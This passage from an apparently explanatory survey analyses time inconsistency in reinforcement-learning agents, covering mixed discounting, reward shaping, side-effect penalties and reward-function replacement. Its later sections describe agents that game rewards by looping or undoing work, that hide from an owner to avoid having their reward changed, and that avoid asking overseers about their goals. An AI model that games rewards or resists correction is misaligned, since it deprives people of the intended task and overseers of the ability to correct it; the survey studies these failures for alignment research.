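The procrastinator avoids the contradiction by returning to equal weights every morning, which violates axiom 2. A designer who writes all the components can prevent the problem by giving them the same discount factor. This is harder when the components represent different people. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a married couple, Alice and Bob, who may not be equally patient.

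### Letting the weights change with time

Harsanyi's theorem gives constant weights only if preferences depend on the present state and not on how the agent reached it. Pitis drops this assumption. His repair multiplies each component's weight by its own discount factor after every step:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × γᵢ.

In the example, both weights start at 1. After one day, the weight of play is 0.5 and the weight of work is 0.9. Play is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the same values as when the agent looked ahead from the first day. The agent therefore works, and it keeps working because the weight of play continues to fall faster than the weight of work.

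The combined reward now depends on history, because a day of play brings less reward later than at the start. Storing the whole history would make the number of possible states grow exponentially, but Pitis's method adds only one number per component to the state. This number is the product of the ratios γᵢ/γ so far, where γᵢ is the component's discount factor and γ is the discount factor for the combined reward. If the discount factors are constant, the number can be calculated from the elapsed time alone.

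The theorem does not determine γ. Pitis mentions the largest individual factor as one option, but he regards the choice as a question of values and leaves it open. Any constant γ gives the same choices in the work and play example, because only the ratio of the two weights matters.

### The objection that the first moment rules

The repaired agent is consistent because it carries out the preferences it had on the first day. Pitis raises this as an objection to his own axiom. Under some mild assumptions, consistency means that the agent's preferences at the first moment dictate its choices at all later ones. On the tenth day, the agent may well value play as highly as it did on the first, but the old weights prevent it from acting on that preference.

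Strotz had already compared a person over time to an endless series of individuals with conflicting interests. One approach is to treat each moment as a separate person and add up their preferences, giving each some weight. Pitis points out that if their values are bounded, the preferences of some finite group of early moments still determine the result. Another approach is to choose the policy that does best in the long run. Among policies that don't depend on time, that policy is to work forever, which gives up a first day of play that would benefit the first decision-maker and harm no later one.

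As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually forgets its old weights. After each step, it mixes the inherited weight with a fresh one:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight.

At η = 1, this is the full repair, and at η = 0 the agent starts afresh every day. In the original example, with γ = 0.9, the rule implies that the agent works from the second day onward if η is above 0.9. If η is between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays for longer before it starts working, and at 0.6 or below it forgets so much that it plays forever.

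Pitis tests the rule on a version in which preferences really do change. Over the first ten steps, the agent's taste for constant play gives way to a taste for occasional play, which it discounts at 0.9 and which pays 0.5 only after a long enough break. The weight of work stays the same. His results are:

| η | Best behaviour | Value by the first step's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
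| 0.50 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.90, the first decision-maker gets 97% of the best possible value, and the agent still comes to act on its new taste. The loss is small because the first decision-maker heavily discounts the distant future. In the original example, playing once and then working for 30 steps is already worth about 3.09 by its weights, which is more than working forever, whatever happens afterwards. However, the table covers only one example and doesn't show how to choose η when the agent's first and later preferences conflict over something more serious.

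### Why the most patient component wins in the end

Sums with several discount factors also have a longer history in operations research. Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria* that they arise when a system combines costs that fall at unrelated rates, such as the cost of computing power and the cost of money. Their main result, in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), is that if the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is an optimal policy that makes no random choices and depends only on the current state and the time. From some step on, this policy is stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state.

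The same paper shows that, even in a finite problem, every policy that is stationary from the beginning may fall short of the best value by some fixed amount. In Pitis's example, the best plan brings 3.20, but no stationary policy brings more than 3.00. The theorem concerns the best plan as judged at the start, so an agent that replans each day with its original weights may never carry it out.

Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, sets out why the policy settles down. After n steps, the weight of a component with discount factor γ₂, relative to that of a more patient one with factor γ₁, has changed by a factor of

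(γ₂/γ₁)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero. In a finite problem, there is also a smallest loss that any single wrong action can cause to the most patient component. Eventually, everything the other components could still gain is worth less than this loss. From then on, the agent takes only actions that are best for the most patient component. If several actions are equally good for it, the next most patient component decides between them, and so on.

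In the work and play example, a wrong action reduces the work component by at least 0.3, because working forever is worth 3.00 and starting a day late is worth 2.70. The play component can never gain more than 1.00. Relative to work, this maximum gain counts for 1.00 on the first day, 0.56 on the second, 0.31 on the third and 0.17 on the fourth. Only the last of these is below 0.3, so Carmon's test guarantees that the agent works from the fourth day at the latest. The agent actually starts on the second day. The test gives a later date because it allows for the largest gain that play could bring.

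The finite setting matters because, with infinitely many states or actions, wrong actions could reduce the patient component's return by arbitrarily small amounts, and there might be no step after which the other components stop affecting the agent's choices.

Giving the impatient component more weight only delays the switch from play to work. If a day of play gave 10 times as much reward, the best plan would be to play for 5 days and then work forever. At 100 times as much, it would be to play for 9 days, and at 1,000 times as much, 13. Each tenfold increase adds about four days of play.

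*Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* points out that if an agent freezes its current preferences, this amounts to forgetting its short-term reward almost entirely, because that reward hardly counts after a few turns. A component can thus lose its influence without being paid out. The procrastinator can still earn 0.5 from play on any day, but its original plan gives that reward less and less weight compared with work.

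To turn such a problem into an ordinary one, Feinberg and Shwartz add the time to the state. The agent can then use the largest discount factor throughout, with the reward

R₁ + (γ₂/γ₁)ⁿ × R₂

at step n. This is the same as Pitis's repair with γ set to the largest individual factor, and Bellman's argument applies again.

### When the amount already received matters

Even an agent with a single discount factor, or none, can break its plans if its goal is not a plain sum of rewards. Suppose the wristband robot can spend the last hour of the evening at either of two bars. At the quiet bar, it earns 2 points for certain. At the busy bar, it earns 6 or 0 with equal probability. The venue might reward the robot for its total points, cap the total at 10, or reward it only for reaching 10.

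| Points so far | Bar | Expected plain total | Expected total, capped at 10 | Chance of reaching 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Quiet | 7 | 7 | 0% |
| 5 | Busy | 8 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 8 | Quiet | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 8 | Busy | 11 | 9 | 50% |

Under the plain total, the busy bar is better by 1 point whatever the robot has already earned. Under the cap or the threshold, the best choice depends on the points already earned. The robot should choose the busy bar if it has 5 points and the quiet bar if it has 8.

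Suppose the robot's goal is to maximize the capped total, and it plans at the start of the evening to choose the quiet bar if it has 8 points. If it then ignores past reward and applies the cap to the last hour alone, it chooses the busy bar, which gives an average of 3 points, over the quiet bar, which gives 2. This breaks its plan, even though its instructions and its information about the bars haven't changed.

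Adding the points so far to the state solves this. The single state "last hour" becomes separate states for "last hour with 5 points" and "last hour with 8 points". If the two are equally likely, a robot that chooses correctly in each gets an average capped total of 8.75. A robot that cannot distinguish them gets at most 8.5, by always choosing the quiet bar. The designer can then define each reward as the increase in the capped total, so that earning 6 points when the robot already has 8 counts as 2. Each increase depends only on the expanded state and the action's result, and the increases add up to the capped total, so the robot is again maximising a plain sum.

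Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this method for a wide class of goals. They call the added number the "stock" and update it by

new stock = (old stock + new reward) / γ.

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. Without discounting, the stock is a running total of rewards plus a starting value, which the designer can choose. With a starting value of −10, the robot reaches its target of 10 if and only if the stock ends at zero or above. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that policies based on the state and the stock are enough for many goals of this kind, though not for every goal. They also trained a neural network to play the video game Pong with the stock as an input. By changing the starting stock, they could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores.

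A risk measure can cause a less obvious reversal. Suppose the venue judges the robot by its average total over the worst half of evenings, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. Each evening now has two hours. In the first, the robot earns 0 or 10 points with equal probability, and in the second it chooses between the same two bars. The worst half of evenings are those when it earns 0 points in the first hour. On those evenings, the robot averages 3 points at the busy bar and 2 at the quiet bar, so it plans to go to the busy bar after a bad start.

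After the bad start, the robot applies the same measure to the remaining hour. The worst half of outcomes brings 0 at the busy bar and 2 at the quiet bar, so the robot changes its plan. Knowing the points so far is not enough to prevent this, because the robot now measures the "worst half" from a later time.

The stock can also fix this if it starts at the right value, such as −10 in this example. The robot then tries to minimise its average shortfall below 10 points. After a bad start, the shortfall is 8 at the quiet bar and an average of 7 at the busy one, so the robot keeps to its original plan.

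Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also describe an approach that applies the risk measure separately at each step, working backwards from the end. This also gives consistent plans, but the robot now plans from the beginning to choose the quiet bar after a bad start, which lowers its average over the worst half of evenings from 3 to 2. A designer therefore has to decide whether the caution should apply to the whole evening or to each hour.

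For one risk measure, the agent can leave past rewards out of its calculations. It maximises

−(1/λ) × ln E[exp(−λ × total)],

where a larger positive λ makes the agent more cautious. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, rewards already received become a common factor and drop out of the comparison. With discounting, though, time still matters. After n steps, the original plan treats the remaining rewards as if the caution parameter were λγⁿ, so the agent should become less cautious as it goes on. If it returned to λ at every step, it could contradict its first plan just as the procrastinator does. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) proves that, with finitely many states, an optimal policy for this measure also becomes stationary from some step on. With infinitely many states, there may be no such policy.

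## Undoing the work after the reward has arrived

An agent can sometimes reverse an achievement and still keep the reward for it. For example, a robot might earn a point as soon as it closes a gate, and keep the point if it opens the gate again. If every closing earns a point, the robot can keep opening and closing the gate to earn more. If another part of its reward penalises it while the gate is shut, it can earn the point and then open the gate to end the penalty.

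### Bonuses that an agent can earn again and again

A bonus meant to help an agent learn can distract it from the task. Murphy warns that a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

A well-known early case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a bicycle while riding it to a particular place. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recount that when the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal, it circled the goal at varying distances and kept collecting reward without ever arriving. They also mention a boat-racing game with rewards for hitting targets along the course, in which the agent drove in circles through the same targets and never finished a lap.

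Suppose a cyclist starts two steps from a goal. Each step towards it earns a bonus of 1, steps away carry no penalty, and arriving earns a further 3 and ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, riding straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.60. Riding one step forward and one step back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this kind in two small mazes, one crossed by a wall and the other by a strip of lava, each with a single gap. The agent earned a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank, and lost nothing when the distance grew. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task. In tests where they always took their most probable action, they went in loops in almost every episode. Agents trained without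 the bonus reached the goal of the walled maze nearly every time.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of bonus that the agent has to give back when it loses ground. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

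F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see what these extra rewards add up to, write out their discounted sum over a task of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears in the sum twice with opposite signs, so these terms cancel. If the task ends in a state with a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whichever route the agent took.

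If the cyclist's potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is −2 at the start, −1 one step closer and 0 at the goal. The extra reward is then 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 for the first step forward and 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 for stepping back to the start.

| Route | Arrival reward | Bonuses the cyclist keeps | Total | Potential-based bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 2.70 | 1.90 | 4.60 | 2.00 | 4.70 |
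| One step forward, one back, then to the goal | 2.19 | 2.54 | 4.73 | 2.00 | 4.19 |
| Forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With potential-based bonuses, only the arrival reward differs between the routes, so the cyclist rides straight to the goal.

The refund for a single loop isn't exact, because going forward and back brings 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38. But the loop also delays everything that follows by two steps, which reduces the remaining bonuses from 2.00 to 1.62, so the total is still 0.38 + 1.62 = 2.00. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore corrects the common statement that a loop generates no shaping reward. Some loops do generate one, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

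Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to any reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this is because F changes every policy's expected total by the same constant, however the environment works. The potential must be bounded if the task goes on forever, and in a task that ends, designers usually set it to 0 in every final state. Bahrpeyma also states the converse, that if a designer knows nothing about the environment or the original reward, no other bonus that depends only on the agent's moves comes with this guarantee, apart from rescaling the reward.

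For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot fix the wristband robot, whose best policy is to give everyone a wristband. Suppose the venue tries to discourage this by assigning a potential of −1 to the state in which an attendee stands at the bar with a wristband, and 0 to every other state. Without discounting, the robot loses a point when such an attendee reaches the bar, but gets it back when the attendee's visit ends. Giving a wristband to someone who looks like a minor still has an expected total reward of 296/300, and refusing still has 0. A penalty without the refund could make the robot careful, but only by changing which policy is best.

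Even when the best policy stays the same, training may not find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained agents with potential-based bonuses, using a potential that rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Falling into the lava also ended the task, so lava had a potential of 0 too. Halfway to the goal, an agent received about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. A capable planner would still avoid the lava, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total either way and only the goal brings the task reward. But agents early in training don't plan that well. With a potential based on straight-line distance and the wider of two fields of view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. This potential didn't clearly speed up learning, but one based on the shortest walkable path did in the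 lava maze.

### When an agent mistakes a means for an end

Designers sometimes create a repeatable bonus accidentally. Marklund and colleagues distinguish terminal goals, which people value for themselves, from instrumental goals, which people value only because they lead to terminal goals. A reward function that scores an instrumental goal as if it were good in itself may give the agent a reason to stop once it reaches that goal.

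The model has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and the agent can try to move to the instrumental goal, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1, and the agent can either stay or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

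With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. If the agent learns a slightly wrong reward function that gives the instrumental goal +1 instead of −1, a round trip earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns 1 point per step, so the agent stays there. Under the person's own reward function, it now averages −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have.

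The main theorem covers reward functions that mix reward with value. Apart from a change of scale, the agent's reward function is

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

where the value of a state counts the reward that the person expects to follow from it, relative to the average. For any fixed β above zero, however small, the theorem states that if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best by the mixed function has a true average of −1. A large M makes the problem worse because it raises the value of the instrumental goal, while a small ε makes visits to the terminal goal rare.

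Such mixtures can arise when a system learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people compare only the reward earned within each clip, but they may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and the system sees unlimited comparisons between single moves, the reward function it learns is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state model, M then needs to be only slightly above 1 for a small ε to produce the worst outcome.

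Their clearest real example comes from a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. Completing the level ends the game and all further reward, but the agent can stand on the ladder indefinitely. The agent, trained on a reward function learned from people, climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

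They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the standard treatment, patients resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first and longer later. If the system earns reward for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, it earns the most by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Its provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then adopt some other instrumental goal. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and no general version exists yet.

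Potential-based shaping shows that value does harm here only because of how the agent receives it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that Ng, Harada and Russell considered the value of a state under the best policy an especially good choice of potential. If the three-state agent kept the true reward and received only the changes in value as bonuses, without discounting, it would gain nothing extra by staying at the instrumental goal, because its potential doesn't change there. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a different remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of its final state, and to learn reward and value as separate functions.

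### Saving a vase and putting it back

An agent can also profit from undoing its work only once, if a penalty is still open when the reward for the work has been paid out. Penalties for side effects can create this situation. A designer cannot list everything that a robot ought not to break, so some methods penalise changes to the world in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study rewards of the form

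task reward − β × deviation from a baseline.

The baseline is a state of the world used as the standard of comparison, and β (unrelated to the mixing weight above) sets the strength of the penalty.

In the Vase environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase breaks in that baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for the rescued vase at every remaining step. After collecting the 50 points, the agent can return the world to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

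Once the agent has received the 50 points, only the penalty still affects its choices. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each step the vase is intact, and 15 steps remain. The agent loses 15 points if it leaves the vase on the floor, but only a few if it puts the vase back, because the penalty stops building up when the vase breaks. A smaller β reduces both losses in proportion, so the agent still prefers to put the vase back. A very large β could stop the offsetting, but only by making the penalty for rescuing the vase larger than the reward.

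The size of a deviation also needs a definition. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts how much harder it has become to reach other states:

deviation = the average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current state, x), 0).

Here R is 1 if the agent is already in x and, in the discounted version, falls as the number of steps needed to reach x grows. They compared this with unreachability, which measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline, and attainable utility, which measures how much the agent's ability to earn various other rewards has changed.

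They tested the combinations on small grid worlds with an agent that learned a table of values over 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300, kept the one with the best performance, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled performance so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the undesired behaviour scored 0. With the do-nothing baseline, the discounted versions of relative reachability and unreachability scored 0 in the Vase environment, so none of the eight β values prevented offsetting. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, since it had nothing to gain by putting the vase back.

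A second environment, Sushi, tests for the opposite fault. A belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, eaten sushi counts as damage, so the agent removes the sushi to stop the person from eating it. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with this baseline.

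Krakovna and colleagues recommend a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then pays for rescuing the vase once, at the moment it earns the 50 points. From the next step on, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, and breaking it would bring a new penalty. The results for discounted relative reachability were:

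| Baseline | Vase environment | Sushi environment |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Keeps the vase safe | Takes the sushi away |
| No action since the start | Puts the vase back | Leaves the sushi alone |
| No action at the latest step | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves the sushi alone |

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The method therefore also compares the predicted outcome of taking each action and then doing nothing more with the predicted outcome of skipping that action.

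Offsetting also depends on the measure. With the do-nothing baseline and undiscounted relative reachability, the agent did not undo the rescue. It could always put the vase back on the belt, so the rescue closed off no states and carried no penalty to reduce. When the measure counted gains in reachability as well as losses, the rescue did carry a penalty, and the agent put the vase back.

### Some offsetting is useful

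In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) later pointed out a drawback of removing the incentive to offset. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no reason to close it on the way out. The do-nothing baseline gives the agent a reason to close it, because the door would have stayed shut if the agent had done nothing. Closing the door is a form of offsetting that the owner would want.

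The same gap can be dangerous. An agent driving along a straight road must first accelerate, after which the car keeps moving by default. If there is a red light ahead, the car will run it if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to brake. Predicting delayed effects adds a penalty when the agent accelerates, but if the task requires acceleration, the agent accepts the penalty and then has no reason to undo the effect.

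The post suggests returning to the do-nothing baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent earns it only in states where the task remains done. In the Vase environment, the designer could give 3 points for each step that the vase is off the belt instead of a single reward of 50. An agent that put the vase back would then lose 3 points per step to avoid a penalty of 1. It would still close the front door, since leaving it open earns nothing. The reward per step has to exceed the penalty per step, so β matters again. Where rewards are rare and hard to spread over many steps, the designer could instead restart the do-nothing baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward.

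### Penalties that make an agent limit itself

Armstrong, who also helped devise the wristband example, found a different problem with some impact penalties, which give an agent a reason to restrict its own future options, even ones it would never use. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, while a penalty based on attainable utility tracks how easily it could reach a red one. The robot gets no reward for reaching the red button, but the penalty applies to every step that changes its distance from that button.

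Suppose the penalty is based on the robot's ability to reach the red button, with the ability to reach it in n steps valued at 0.9ⁿ. The robot starts 7 steps from the red button and walks to the blue button, which is 3 steps from the red one. If it adds up the penalties without discounting them, they telescope to 0.9³ − 0.9⁷, or about 0.25. Now suppose the robot can first block itself from pressing the red button during the next 8 turns, with no other downside. It then couldn't press the button until turn 9, so the penalty for blocking is 0.9⁷ − 0.9⁹, or about 0.09. After that, walking closer doesn't let it press the button any sooner, so it reaches the blue button without further penalties.

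The procrastinator with two discount factors would give up some reward to be restricted because it expects to misbehave later. This robot would never have pressed the red button even without the restriction, but it gives up reward to reduce an ability that the penalty measures.

Armstrong counts an agent as time-inconsistent if it would give up reward to constrain its later choices. This differs slightly from asking whether the agent will keep to its plan, though the same agents often fail both tests. In a follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong considers two possible causes of the inconsistency. One is that the stepwise baseline resets every turn, and the other is that the penalty calculation includes a search over the agent's own possible actions.

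He concludes that the search causes the problem. If a penalty depends only on the current state and a fixed baseline, it is an ordinary reward function, and the agent has no incentive to constrain itself. This remains true with a stepwise baseline, because the penalty then depends only on the previous and current states. But attainable utility measures the most the agent could achieve, so it changes when the agent removes one of its own options. Relative reachability also changes, because it counts the steps the agent would need by the quickest route.

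This diagnosis depends on how the restriction is modelled. Instead of removing an action from the robot's list, the restriction could be part of the state, such as a jammed wheel that makes "go south" have the same effect as "stand still". The list of actions then never changes, so the penalty is formally an ordinary reward function again and the robot counts as time-consistent, but it would still jam its own wheel to reduce the penalty.

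## Replacing one reward function with another

The robot that jams its own wheel has the same reward function throughout. But people also replace an agent's reward function while the agent is in use, to correct a mistake or give the agent a new job. Depending on what the agent maximises, it may have a reason to prevent the replacement, a reason to bring it about, or neither.

Suppose the venue stops adding its two rewards together. The wristband robot has only the early component while it works at the door, and when it moves to the bar, a manager replaces that component with the drinks reward. If the robot maximises all the reward it will receive that evening, it still gives everyone a wristband, because the same amounts arrive at the same times. But if it judges the whole evening by the function it has at the door, only the early component counts, so it refuses people who look like minors.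 Once at the bar, it judges by the drinks reward and serves people with wristbands, so it does both jobs as the venue wanted.

### Three totals an agent could maximise

Let Rₜ be the reward function in force at step t, let k be the present step, and let R_A and R_B be the old and new functions. The agent could maximise any of these totals over its future steps:

| Objective | Total |
|---|---|
| Reward as paid | Σ Rₜ(sₜ) |
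| Present function | Σ Rₖ(sₜ) |
| Fixed sum | Σ [R_A(sₜ) + R_B(sₜ)] |

An agent with the second objective is a current-reward agent, or current-RF agent in the literature. It judges all future outcomes by its current reward function, and when that function changes, it uses the new one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a design in which a program can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function.

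Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of current-reward agent, "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. A TI-considering agent foresees that it will act on the new reward function after a change and plans around this, much like a sophisticated planner. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would follow its present function to the end, like a naive planner.

The objectives come apart when the agent can influence the replacement. Suppose the greenhouse robot has time for one job in the afternoon, and picking tomatoes earns 6 points. At noon the owner will replace the picking reward with a reward for sweeping, unless the robot hides, which costs it 1 point. The numbers in brackets compare the total for the robot's choice with the total for the alternative:

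| Objective | Sweeping earns 2 | Sweeping earns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as paid | Hides (5 against 2) | Meets the owner (10 against 5) |
| Present function, change foreseen | Hides (5 against 0) | Hides (5 against 0) |
| Present function, change ignored | Meets the owner (6 against 5) | Meets the owner (6 against 5) |
| Fixed sum | Meets the owner and picks (6 against 5) | Meets the owner and sweeps (10 against 9) |

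A robot that maximises the reward it actually receives prefers whichever function gives it more points. If sweeping earned 10 points and the owner was not planning to come, the robot would give up as much as 4 points to bring about the change. A current-reward robot that foresees the change hides no matter how many points sweeping would earn, because its present function gives no points for a swept floor. A current-reward robot that ignores the change expects to spend the afternoon picking whether or not it hides, so it has no reason to give up points to hide.

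With the fixed sum, the owner's visit doesn't affect the reward, so the robot doesn't hide, but it also doesn't change tasks in response to the visit. If sweeping earns 2 points, the robot keeps picking after the owner has asked for a clean floor, and if sweeping earns 10, it sweeps even on days when nobody asks.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate these differences with a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The agent moves objects by pushing them from a neighbouring square. At each step, its reward is

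(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area).

Each setting is either +1 or −1 and has its own square on the grid. When the agent steps on a setting's square, that setting flips. The user, who wants diamonds, also occupies a square. When the agent visits it, the diamond setting becomes +1 and the rock setting becomes −1. At the start, the diamond setting is −1 and the rock setting is +1, so the agent earns reward for rocks.

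Suppose the goal area has room for two rocks and a diamond. Once the agent has finished moving things, its reward per step depends on what happened to the settings:

| What the agent does first | What it then collects | Reward as paid, per step | Value by the original function, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the settings alone and avoids the user | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flips the diamond setting and avoids the user | Two rocks and the diamond | 3 | 1 |
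| Visits the user | The diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent, which maximises the reward it receives, flips the diamond setting and collects everything. A current-reward agent that foresees changes to its reward function uses the last column. It avoids the user, because after a correction it would collect the diamond, which its present function counts as −1. It also avoids the settings, because flipping one would lead it to collect the diamond along with the rocks, reducing the total value under its present function from 2 to 1.

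A current-reward agent that ignores changes expects to collect two rocks whatever happens to the settings, so it values all three rows at 2. It will not take a detour to avoid the user or to reach the settings. If the user's square lies on its route, the user corrects it.

The agent may still change a setting by accident. If the shortest way to a rock crosses a setting's square, the agent walks across and flips the setting, because it doesn't count the change as a loss. For the same reason, a stranger could get it to accept a new reward function by offering one extra rock. An agent that foresees changes would resist both. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the two forms depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

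### Collecting rocks and then removing them

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function can undo its own earlier work. Suppose it has two rocks in the goal area for 10 steps before it happens to meet the user. With the corrected settings, it spends 5 steps clearing the rocks out and then keeps the diamond there for 20 steps. Under the original function, these 35 steps earn 20 + 10 − 20 = 10, while leaving the rocks in place would have earned 70. Under the corrected function, they earn −20 − 10 + 20 = −10, while having the diamond there from the start would have earned 35.

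This makes the agent time-inconsistent, but the reversal is what the user asked for, and preventing it would mean preventing the correction.

The more serious drawback is that some actions can't be reversed. Everitt and colleagues point out that current-reward agents care only about the present objective and may make a later one impossible to achieve. For example, an agent currently rewarded for rocks might push the diamond into a corner to clear a path. Because it can only push, it can't get the diamond out again when the user later corrects the reward. An agent unsure which reward function it would later have might keep the diamond within reach, which is one attraction of uninfluenceable learning.

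### Where the claims about current-reward agents fail

The results for the grid depend on assumptions about the reward function. Everitt and colleagues identify these assumptions by drawing causal influence diagrams and checking which arrows would give the agent another reason to influence its future reward function.

The first assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it has no direct effect on the world outside the agent. The assumption fails if other people or machines can inspect the function and react to it. An agent might then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate.

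Second, the function must score the state of the world the same way regardless of which function is installed at the time. A function that gave a point for every day it remained installed would break this rule, and its agent would protect it to keep earning points. A function that scored each future day by whatever function was installed on that day would also break the rule, and would turn the agent back into one that maximises the reward it actually receives.

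The third assumption is that changes to the reward function carry no information about how the world works. In practice, a user's correction may contain such information, and an agent might provoke corrections to learn from them. The assumption is unnecessary for an agent that ignores changes if it also plans as though it will never see its later reward functions.

Under the first two assumptions, an agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no instrumental goal to influence that function. Under all three, an agent that foresees changes can have only one such goal, which is to preserve its reward function. Everitt and colleagues also assume that some reward function always exists, so it can't break down. They accept that many real settings will not fully meet these conditions, and recommend judging case by case how far each condition fails.

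### Omohundro's argument that agents preserve their goals

The greenhouse robot that hides from its owner illustrates a well-known argument. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent with a new goal would stop working towards the old one, so the change is a loss by the old goal's standards. He calls such tendencies drives because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, though he allows that some exceptional systems would want to modify their goals.

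The argument applies to an agent that judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour. Without this foresight, the agent sees no loss to prevent. If it instead maximises whatever reward it receives, it may replace its reward function with one that gives more reward, as the standard agent does on the grid.

An agent can also resist learning what its goal should be. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is evenly split on whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it asks, it will do whatever they answer. Its current values give each goal half weight, so one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome with equal probability, for an average of 1. Causing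 three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

If the agent instead judges each outcome by the values it will hold after hearing the answer, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3. Asking then has an average value of 2, so the agent asks. However, this agent resembles the one that maximises reward as paid and has a related fault. If it can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it again prefers not to know. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to hear "cake".

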